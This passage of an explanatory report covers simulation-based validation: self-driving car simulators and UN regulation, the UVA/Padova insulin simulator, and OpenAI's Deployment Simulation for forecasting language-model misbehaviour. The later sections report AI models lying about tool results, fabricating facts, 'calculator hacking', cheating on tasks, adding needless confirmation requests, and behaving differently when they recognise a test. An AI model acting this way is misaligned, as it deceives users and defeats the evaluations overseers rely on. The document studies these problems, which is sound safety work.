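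This correlation is so high partly because each simulation used the same driving software as the real drive it was meant to match and started from a recording of that drive. It shows that the simulator can reproduce ordinary drives. If new software took a different path, the simulation would depend more on the reconstructed views and on how other road users react, so engineers would have to measure the correlation again.

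The method does not work for failures that never occur in the real tests. Suppose engineers score a crash as 1 and a safe drive as 0, and all 100 real drives are safe. The real scores do not vary, so the correlation cannot be measured and the best β for the data is 0. The simulated drives then drop out of the formula, however many crashes they contain. The formula gives a crash rate of 0 with a variance of 0, although 100 safe drives are compatible with a crash rate of up to 3%. Even if engineers knew that the correlation was 0.9, the results would be equivalent to 526 safe drives, which would rule out only crash rates above about 0.6%.

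Engineers can measure near misses instead of fatal crashes, because they can record how close the car came to another vehicle on every drive. They then have to show that cars with fewer near misses also have fewer fatal crashes. That link is plausible for a driver who follows too closely, but not for software that drives perfectly until it fails to recognise something. *Sim2Val* states that its method estimates average performance and that developers still need to test rare, severe failures separately. The method also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real driving, whereas engineers usually choose situations that look difficult.

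### What UN rules require of a simulator

UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied to automated lane keeping since 2021, allows manufacturers to use simulation for situations that are difficult to test on a track or a road. They must show which situations the simulator covers and that it is valid for them, including how well its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes. US medical regulators, by contrast, have accepted simulated patients in place of animal tests for insulin pumps.

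The UN has also published broader guidelines for automated driving, called the New Assessment/Test Method. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad note that these ask manufacturers for evidence that their whole set of simulation tools is credible. The evidence should cover:

- what the tools can simulate, and the risks of relying on them
- how accurately they reproduce measured data
- whether their data and algorithms are sound
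- what training and experience their users need
- whether they suit the roads and conditions in which the car will drive.

Guidelines alone do not bind manufacturers. At the start of 2026, a binding UN regulation on automated driving more generally was still a draft.

Requiring a correlation with physical tests is sensible, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the authority that approves the car. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad report that there are no universally accepted standards for evaluating simulation tools, and participants in the Volvo project wanted explicit accuracy limits for particular tests. A correlation of 0.9 might be enough to estimate an average following distance, but it would not help predict how the car would respond to an object absent from both the simulated and physical tests.

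### The truck towed backwards

Waymo's cars encountered such an object in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that it stretched across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup's orientation did not match the movement of the two trucks. The company tested a correction, updated its fleet by mid-January 2024 and then formally recalled the earlier software, which had run on 444 vehicles. The earlier software's release tests had not exposed the error.

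The repeated collision also shows a weakness in treating miles as independent. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, while two human drivers who meet the same strange truck may react differently. If a fault appears only in a rare situation, a fleet can drive millions of miles without a sign of it and then have several crashes in one day.

A simulator could quite easily have reproduced this encounter with a truck being towed at an angle, since it needs no unusual physics. But somebody had to think of the scenario, or a tool had to generate it by chance. Waymo can now replay the encounter for every new version of its software, which protects against this error but not against errors in situations nobody has imagined.

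## Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they need lifelong treatment with insulin from injections or a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which over the years can damage the eyes, kidneys and heart. Too much can lower glucose enough to kill within hours, because the brain runs mainly on glucose and stores only a few minutes' supply. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and anything below 70 counts as hypoglycaemia.

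An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump through a control program. This closed-loop control corrects slowly because insulin has to pass from the skin into the blood before it acts, and the sensor's readings lag behind blood glucose. The controller can stop the pump and the wearer can eat sugar, but insulin already delivered keeps working. A controller that learned by trial and error on a patient could therefore make a fatal mistake before it had learned to dose safely.

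*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports a simulation of a failure that nobody could test on a person, an insulin pump stuck at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour. The blood glucose of a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes. Stopping the pump at that point would have been far too late, because it had already delivered about 94 units, roughly two days' insulin for the average adult in the simulated population.

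### Three hundred virtual patients

The researchers used the UVA/Padova simulator, which teams at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova had built to test insulin controllers. Its equations follow glucose and insulin through the body. Let G be the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and T the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. Then

dG/dt = L + M − B − K − k₁G + k₂T,

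where L is the liver's output, M the glucose arriving from a meal, B the constant consumption of the brain and red blood cells, and K the loss through the kidneys. The last two terms describe the flow between the two groups of tissues.

Insulin reduces the liver's output and increases the slower tissues' consumption, both after a delay. Its effect on consumption, X, follows

dX/dt = p(I − I₀ − X),

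where I is the insulin in the blood, I₀ its resting level and p the speed of the response. If p were 0.03 per minute, for illustration, half of the effect would remain 23 minutes after the insulin in the blood had returned to its resting level. Further equations add the delay between the skin and the blood.

The original model has 26 adjustable parameters, and each virtual patient is one set of values for them. The simulator contains 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. It also imitates particular pumps and sensors, including sensor errors that persist from one reading to the next. Isolation is simple because the controller sends its doses to equations instead of a real pump. Simulating a day for one patient takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so simulating a day for all 300 takes under ten minutes.

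Most of the model's parameter values came from people without diabetes. The builders needed measurements of how glucose moved through the body after a meal, and had them only for 204 healthy volunteers (Visentin, 2016, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*). The builders then replaced the model's natural insulin secretion with a pump and changed some of the average values to suit diabetes. They assumed that people with diabetes differ from one another as much as healthy people do.

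### What the simulator replaced

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing insulin controllers. Three months later, it allowed a human trial of a controller, with simulation as the only evidence that the controller was safe and effective.

The decision removed a step before human trials, but all of the human trials were still required. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". The FDA had accepted the simulator for certain preclinical experiments, and its builders warned against claiming more. Later papers often overstate the decision by describing the simulator as FDA-approved.

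It is reasonable to prefer virtual patients to animals for testing insulin controllers. A few animals cannot represent the differences among people with diabetes, whereas a simulator can include patients who respond unusually strongly or weakly to insulin. Researchers can also repeat a simulated test exactly with a different controller. Some researchers still use animals. Lal, Maikawa and colleagues (2021) compared controllers on live pigs in *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes*.

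### Too few dangerous lows

The first version of the simulator was least accurate on hypoglycaemia, where accuracy mattered most. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in human trials of closed-loop systems than in simulation.

The simulator's builders released a corrected version in 2013, described in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014). In the new version, insulin acts more strongly as glucose falls towards dangerously low levels. It also includes glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose. To match the targets in recent trials, the builders lowered the virtual patients' average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL, which is closer to dangerously low levels.

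Visentin compared both versions with data from 24 patients, who each ate dinner and breakfast on two occasions. For each of the 96 meals, Visentin gave 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin as the real patient and selected the one whose glucose best matched the patient's.

| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of hypoglycaemia | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
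| Readings in hypoglycaemia that the simulator matched acceptably | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |

Both versions acceptably matched more than 99% of the readings at normal and high glucose levels, so an overall accuracy score could have hidden that the 2008 version failed to reproduce half of the dangerous episodes.

This comparison favoured the simulator because the best of 100 virtual patients was chosen after seeing the real result. The match shows that the population contains a similar case, but a doctor could not have known beforehand which virtual patient to trust. The virtual patients also received the insulin doses from the recording. Like replaying a recorded drive, this tests the simulation but not how it interacts with a controller. In a closed loop, a small error in the simulated glucose changes the controller's dose, which changes the glucose again.

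*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* comes closer to testing that interaction, using a different simulator. The study matched real patients with virtual ones by weight and insulin needs, then compared their results under the same controller, meals and exercise. The results did not differ significantly. But the study tested only one controller, and it included 20 real patients, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. That is too few to rule out differences that could matter.

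### The same breakfast at dinner time

A patient's sensitivity to insulin varies through the day, but the 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova simulator treated it as constant. Kovatchev and colleagues knew about this omission but lacked the data to correct it. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Visentin found that no single virtual patient could reproduce a real person's response to both meals. Dalla Man and colleagues acknowledged that the simulator was valid only for a single meal, so a good result over several simulated days was weak evidence of real-world performance.

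A study of 20 patients supplied some of the missing data. On average, insulin worked less well at breakfast than at lunch or dinner, although the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) extended the simulator to a full day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*. Because the patients varied so much, they sorted them into seven daily patterns and assigned one pattern to each virtual patient. The extended simulator also includes the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning.

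A correction to the simulator protects patients only if developers use it. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* still used a commercial version of the simulator with constant insulin sensitivity, and acknowledged that this could limit the value of tests with several meals. Exercise can lower glucose sharply, but *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the UVA/Padova simulator does not model it.

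### From the hospital to the home

The first human trials took place under close supervision. The University of Virginia reported in 2009 that researchers had tested the new system on 20 patients in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. Closed-loop control reduced episodes of hypoglycaemia at night from 23 under conventional dosing to 5.

Later trials moved to hotels, research houses and diabetes camps, and then to patients' homes. These settings introduced problems that supervised patients rarely have. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* recommends that, before home trials begin, researchers simulate lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures and wrong estimates of a meal's carbohydrates.

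Designers can also put a separate safety program between the controller and the pump. It predicts glucose levels, accounting for insulin still active from earlier doses, and reduces or suspends delivery if glucose may fall too low. The program can be much simpler than the controller and therefore easier to test. But it can only withhold insulin, so it has to act before glucose is low. If it relies on the same sensor as the controller, one falsely high reading can cause errors in both.

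Haidar, Legault and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas)*, tested a closed-loop system on 36 adults in everyday life without remote monitoring. The participants used the system for 12 days, and used a pump and sensor without a controller linking them for another 12 days. Automation increased the time their glucose was in the target range from 61% to 69% and reduced the time below it from 3.5% to 1.6%.

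By then, such systems were already on the market. The FDA approved the first one in 2016, according to NEJM Journal Watch. It was a hybrid system, which adjusts background insulin while the wearer still requests doses for meals. The FDA has since approved Control-IQ, a system based on the Virginia group's research, for people aged two and older.

### Neural networks that copy a tested controller

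Most established controllers use explicit rules or a mathematical model of the patient. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues tested a neural network instead, in a trial described in the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). Fifteen adults stayed at a hotel and used the network and a conventional controller in random order, each for about 20 hours, knowing which system they were using.

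The two systems performed almost equally. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports 86.1% of time in the target range with the network and 87.5% with the conventional controller, and 1.9% and 1.8% of time below the range. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which could allow it to run on the pump itself.

The similarity was intended. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), describes the network as an implementation of the conventional controller, which researchers had already tested in three randomised trials. Copying a tested controller makes validation easier, because engineers can give both programs the same inputs and compare the doses. The human trial adds little evidence about rare overdoses. Even if all 15 sessions on the network passed without one, the trial would rule out only overdose rates above about 18% per session.

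A smaller network followed in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025). *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, reports that the network took up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. On past data, 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's, and the doses were identical when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Six adults used the network for a week of everyday life and their usual commercial system for another week. With the network, they spent 67.7% of the time in the target range without announcing meals.

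Automatic meal detection creates a new risk of insulin overdose. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that recognises meals from glucose readings and delivers insulin for them. The network detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes. But about one in six of its detections was false, and a controller cannot remove insulin it has delivered for a meal that nobody has eaten. A designer can limit the harm by making the automatic dose smaller, but this leaves glucose higher after real meals.

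### Reinforcement learning on virtual patients

Reinforcement learning could produce a controller that does more than copy an existing one, but it has to try bad doses to learn that they are bad, so researchers have tested most of these controllers only in simulation. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* cites a study in which one such controller reduced the total time that 30 simulated patients spent in hypoglycaemia by 99.8%, from 4,610 days to 6. An ethical trial could not have let real patients spend that long in hypoglycaemia for comparison.

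Newer work adds protection against dangerous doses. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) combine guidance during dosing with a later correction. They say concerns about safety and training efficiency have held back clinical use. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested a controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children in an open-source copy of the UVA/Padova simulator.

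*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* used hospital records from 5,228 patients, rather than a simulator, to train a system that recommends insulin doses. Its estimated results were better than the clinicians', but the records cover only the doses clinicians actually gave.

### Designing and testing on the same simulator

Many developers design a controller on the same simulator they later use to test it. Dalla Man and colleagues list the "design, testing, and validation" of controllers among the simulator's uses. *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, 2007), which reports a simulated trial of a controller, has three authors who also helped build the simulator. If the simulator underestimates how strongly insulin acts at low glucose, a controller designed on it may give too much insulin, and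 a test on the same simulator will not show the harm.

Simulation is usually defended as a way to reject bad controllers, not to prove that the others are good. In one of Kovatchev and colleagues' tests, a common type of controller gave too much insulin after meals and caused hypoglycaemia a few hours later, as had happened in people. It makes sense to reject such a design, or at least adjust it, before anyone wears it.

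A simulator can be useful for screening controllers without being very accurate. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed controllers are dangerous, and that the simulator rejects 80% of the dangerous ones and none of the others. Four of the remaining 84 controllers are then dangerous, which is about 5% instead of 20%, and researchers have to find those four through supervised human trials.

The reply is weaker when developers revise a rejected controller until it passes. If every version is dangerous but has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of the first five will pass. Reinforcement learning makes far more revisions, and it can exploit the simulator's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller did. The simulator therefore screens out dangerous controllers best when developers have not used it to tune them.

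Developers could keep a second simulator, with different equations, for a final test. Holding back some of the first simulator's virtual patients would help less, because they all share that simulator's omissions. Dalla Man and colleagues counted 32 academic research groups that had used the 2008 version, which produced too few episodes of dangerously low glucose and so could have made many controllers look safer than they were. Human trials exposed that error, but they are unlikely to expose the opposite one, because a controller that the simulator wrongly rejects may never be tested in people.

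## Forecasting a language model's behaviour before release

Designers of insulin controllers test them on equations that describe a patient. Nobody has such equations for chatbot users, but a chatbot's developer usually has records of what they wrote. Before releasing a new language model, OpenAI uses its records from ChatGPT to estimate how often the model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called Deployment Simulation, and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release.

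Developers test language models before release, mostly with prompts written or selected to provoke failures. Such tests can show that a model is capable of a failure, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use, because ordinary users seldom write such prompts.

### Old conversations, new replies

Deployment Simulation starts with a random sample of messages from recent conversations with the current model. The researchers cut off each conversation at the sampled message, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, another language model uses a separate set of instructions to count the replies that show it, and their rate is the forecast. After the release, the researchers count misbehaviour the same way in real conversations with the new model.

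No user receives the simulated replies, so a harmful one does no damage. But the method has the same limitation as replaying a recorded drive to test a self-driving car. The earlier replies in each conversation came from the old model, and the user cannot react to the new model. The researchers simulated only one reply per conversation because simulating several had not meaningfully improved their estimates in early experiments.

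The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

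### Forecasts and later counts

The table compares some of the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 with the rates in real use, in cases per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
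| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as forecast. The rate of calculator hacking also tripled, but the forecast had predicted a decrease and was about 21 times too low.

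OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, uses real messages that made earlier models misbehave. It covers only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Across the three new releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

Three of the older method's six errors concern extremist content. None of the four models failed any of the older tests for it, so the method could not predict a change in either direction. Without these three cases, Deployment Simulation predicted the correct direction for 9 of 10 large changes, and the older method for 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the older method did slightly better, with 9 correct directions against 8. Deployment Simulation therefore seems most useful for detecting large changes, including changes in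 behaviour that the older tests fail to provoke. The evidence is limited, though, because only four of the 13 large changes belong to the GPT-5.4 forecast.

A forecaster can also simply assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. To compare this assumption with the simulation, the researchers calculated a loss for each kind of misbehaviour:

loss = −(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) ÷ N,

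where p is the forecast rate, N the number of real replies checked and K the number that showed the misbehaviour. A lower loss means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. Deployment Simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it had no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. Common behaviours weigh more heavily in this average. Underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 did more harm to the score than underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

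The researchers also compared the forecasts by how many times too high or too low they were. By this measure, the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The no-change assumption was easier to beat on those 11 because it is by definition wrong by at least that factor for each of them. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change.

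Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts for three releases. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which raises the correlation for any sensible forecast. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The timing of the forecasts also matters, as in the predict-first experiments on fusion plasmas. The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After making the simulation more realistic, they registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real counts. The original forecasts were not significantly better than either the no-change assumption or Challenging Prompts. The new ones clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but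 the advantage shrank when the researchers corrected a mistake in the comparison, and they say the final result should not count as confirmation. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered without mentioning the revision.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the software around the model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra simulation after the release. The original forecast came from GPT-5.4 continuing conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2. In the extra simulation, GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4 itself. If A is the rate of misbehaviour in the extra simulation, then

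real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ A) × (A ÷ forecast).

The ratio of the real rate to A is the environment error, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same and only the surrounding software differs. The ratio of A to the forecast is the conversation error, because both come from the same model in the same simulated environment. The two errors can partly cancel, for example if the simulated environment makes a behaviour too rare and the old conversations make it too common.

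The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the researchers' worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, because calculator hacking needs a working browser and a simulation that reproduces the browser badly could easily suppress it.

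The conversation error was small partly because each model was released within four months of the previous one, and people probably used them for much the same things. The researchers warn that their results do not show how well the method would work for a model that could suddenly do much more.

Developers could use the same comparison to find faults in a simulation before a release. They can simulate the current model on its own conversations and compare the resulting rates with the known rates from real use. GPT-5.2 engaged in calculator hacking 11 times per 100,000 replies in real use, so a simulation in which it almost never did so would have exposed the fault before the release. The check would miss an environment error that affects only the new model.

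Using newer conversations may be enough to reduce the conversation error. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release, so it is hard to say how much newer conversations would help.

### Tool responses from a second model

Testers can easily isolate a chat reply by sending it to a grader instead of a user. Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to isolate. OpenAI's coding agent Codex edits files, runs programs and sends network requests, and one task can involve hundreds of these tool calls. To continue an old session realistically, a new model needs the files and services as they were at that point in the session, and engineers can rarely restore all of them. They could connect the unreleased model to live systems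 instead, but it might cause the kind of harm they want to forecast, such as leaking private data or deleting something important.

Williams and colleagues avoid this by having a second language model invent the tools' responses to the agent's commands. The idea comes from ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023 to look for risky behaviour in agents without connecting them to real tools.

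A language model cannot guess the contents of a particular file, so the researchers gave the tool simulator several aids:

- **The original session.** If the new model repeats a command from the old session, the simulator can return the same result. This also reproduces service failures, which often lead agents to misbehave.
- **A copy of the code.** The simulator can run commands on the files as they were at the time, inside an isolated container, as long as the commands need no network.
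- **Past tool responses.** A database of commands and results from other sessions shows what a typical response looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a real service would have returned.

Read-only access is the weakest part of the isolation because a lookup can send private data to the service, and a wrongly set permission could let it change records.

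The researchers tested the simulator with about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own employees. In each comparison, a judge based on GPT-5.4 received one opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

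A simulated response can be convincing but false. If an agent tries to delete a database, the simulator might report success when the real server would have refused, or the reverse. The simulator and the judge also used the same model, GPT-5.4, so the judge could miss mistakes that GPT-5.4 tends to make. The researchers tuned the two against each other over eight rounds, which may have made the simulator's responses convincing to this particular judge without making them accurate. Developers who build artificial websites for testing agents also have trouble making them realistic.

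Comparing misbehaviour rates gives better evidence. When GPT-5.4 continued sessions in the simulated environment, it misbehaved about as often as in real sessions, roughly within the margin of error. The same environment predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens a test when the model behaves differently because of it. Suppose the model recognises a fraction a of the tests, fails at rate f₁ when it recognises a test and at rate f₂ when it does not. Then

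measured failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂.

When a model recognises nearly all of its tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour gives almost no information about how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test, which is the rate that matters most in real use. For example, if a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise, and recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is 0.01%. That is a hundred times too low, and running more tests of the same kind does not correct it.

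Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using replies that were all written by GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The third and broadest measure counted metagaming, any reasoning about how people check or grade the model.

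| Measure | Alignment tests | Capability tests | Simulated deployment | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0% | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.84–29.1% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

The model easily recognised ordinary tests, often from their format alone, such as an exam-style question. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated conversations closely resembled real ones on the first measure, but the model showed slightly less awareness in them on the other two. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggested that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspect a test, which could explain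 the lower awareness in simulation.

These averages come mostly from harmless conversations, so they do not show that the simulation is equally convincing in the few conversations where a serious failure is possible.

Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes six models whose internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. A simple classifier using this activity could rank a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time. A model may therefore distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, so searching its written reasoning can miss some evaluation awareness.

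The measured rates also depend on the method. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that changing which model wrote the real-use transcripts can change which models seem most aware of being tested. A question that detects awareness well in one model can do little better than chance with another. OpenAI's comparison avoids the transcript problem because the same model wrote all the replies, but it relied on one detector.

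Models' awareness that they are being tested can also increase quickly. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found this awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had shown almost none a few months earlier.

### Better or worse behaviour in tests

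Some evidence supports the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which researchers suppressed an internal signal that distinguished tests from conversations. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

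Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

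The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that the test measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because it treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts to test this explanation. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised their success rate and naming the wrong one lowered it. A developer therefore cannot correct a test result by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse, because the error can go in either direction.

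Simulations built from real conversations may also become easier to recognise. According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal even these simulations. It adds that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The 49.5% result for simulated tools came from a GPT-5.4 judge, so developers would have to repeat the comparison with newer models.

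### A developer checking its own forecasts

OpenAI developed Deployment Simulation, tested it on its own models and used one of those models to identify misbehaviour. The conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the counts. The researchers did publish unfavourable results, including the failed comparison with the no-change assumption and the 21-fold error, which makes their account more credible. But if the grading model made the same mistake before and after release, the mistake would affect both the forecast and the real count, so comparing them would not reveal it.

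The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. For example, they count a false statement as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates the model knew it was false. Outsiders cannot see this reasoning, and future models may write less of it or make it harder to interpret.

Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, as a partial substitute for the private conversations. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat works much less well for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents' work than for the rest. Only OpenAI could measure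 these errors, because measuring them requires the private counts.

### Rare failures and new situations

Deployment Simulation is much less useful for one-shot behaviours than for common misbehaviour. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day on a service that answered 100 million messages a day. That frequency might be tolerable for needless requests for confirmation, but not for deleting the only copy of someone's records.

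By the rule of three, developers would need about 30 million simulated replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. With 1 million replies, the chance would be only about 10%. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is limited to more common behaviours, because the researchers assume that it reliably finds only those that appear at least ten times. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, this means a rate of about one in 35,000. The main evidence that the audit works is retrospective, in that it would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1.

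Developers could find rare failures more efficiently by oversampling risky conversations and then adjusting the measured failure rate to correct for it. If every failure of some kind occurred in an identifiable 1% of conversations, sampling only from those would find failures 100 times as fast, and dividing the resulting rate by 100 would give the rate for all conversations. But if some failures happened elsewhere, the estimate would be too low. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as future work.

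No sampling method can find situations that are missing from the old conversations. If a new model is the first that can operate a company's payment system, those conversations include no requests to do so. This gap is serious for one-shot behaviours because irreversible actions often depend on a new ability.

Developers still need to construct dangerous situations, even though GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the ordinary tests as tests. One compromise is to base them on real records. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may still recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

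## Software agents in a simulated web and a simulated shop

OpenAI could test a coding agent with tool responses simulated by a second language model because those responses are text. Testing an agent that uses a web browser requires whole websites that respond when the agent clicks, scrolls and types. Google Chrome's auto browse mode uses such an agent to visit sites and fill in forms for the user.

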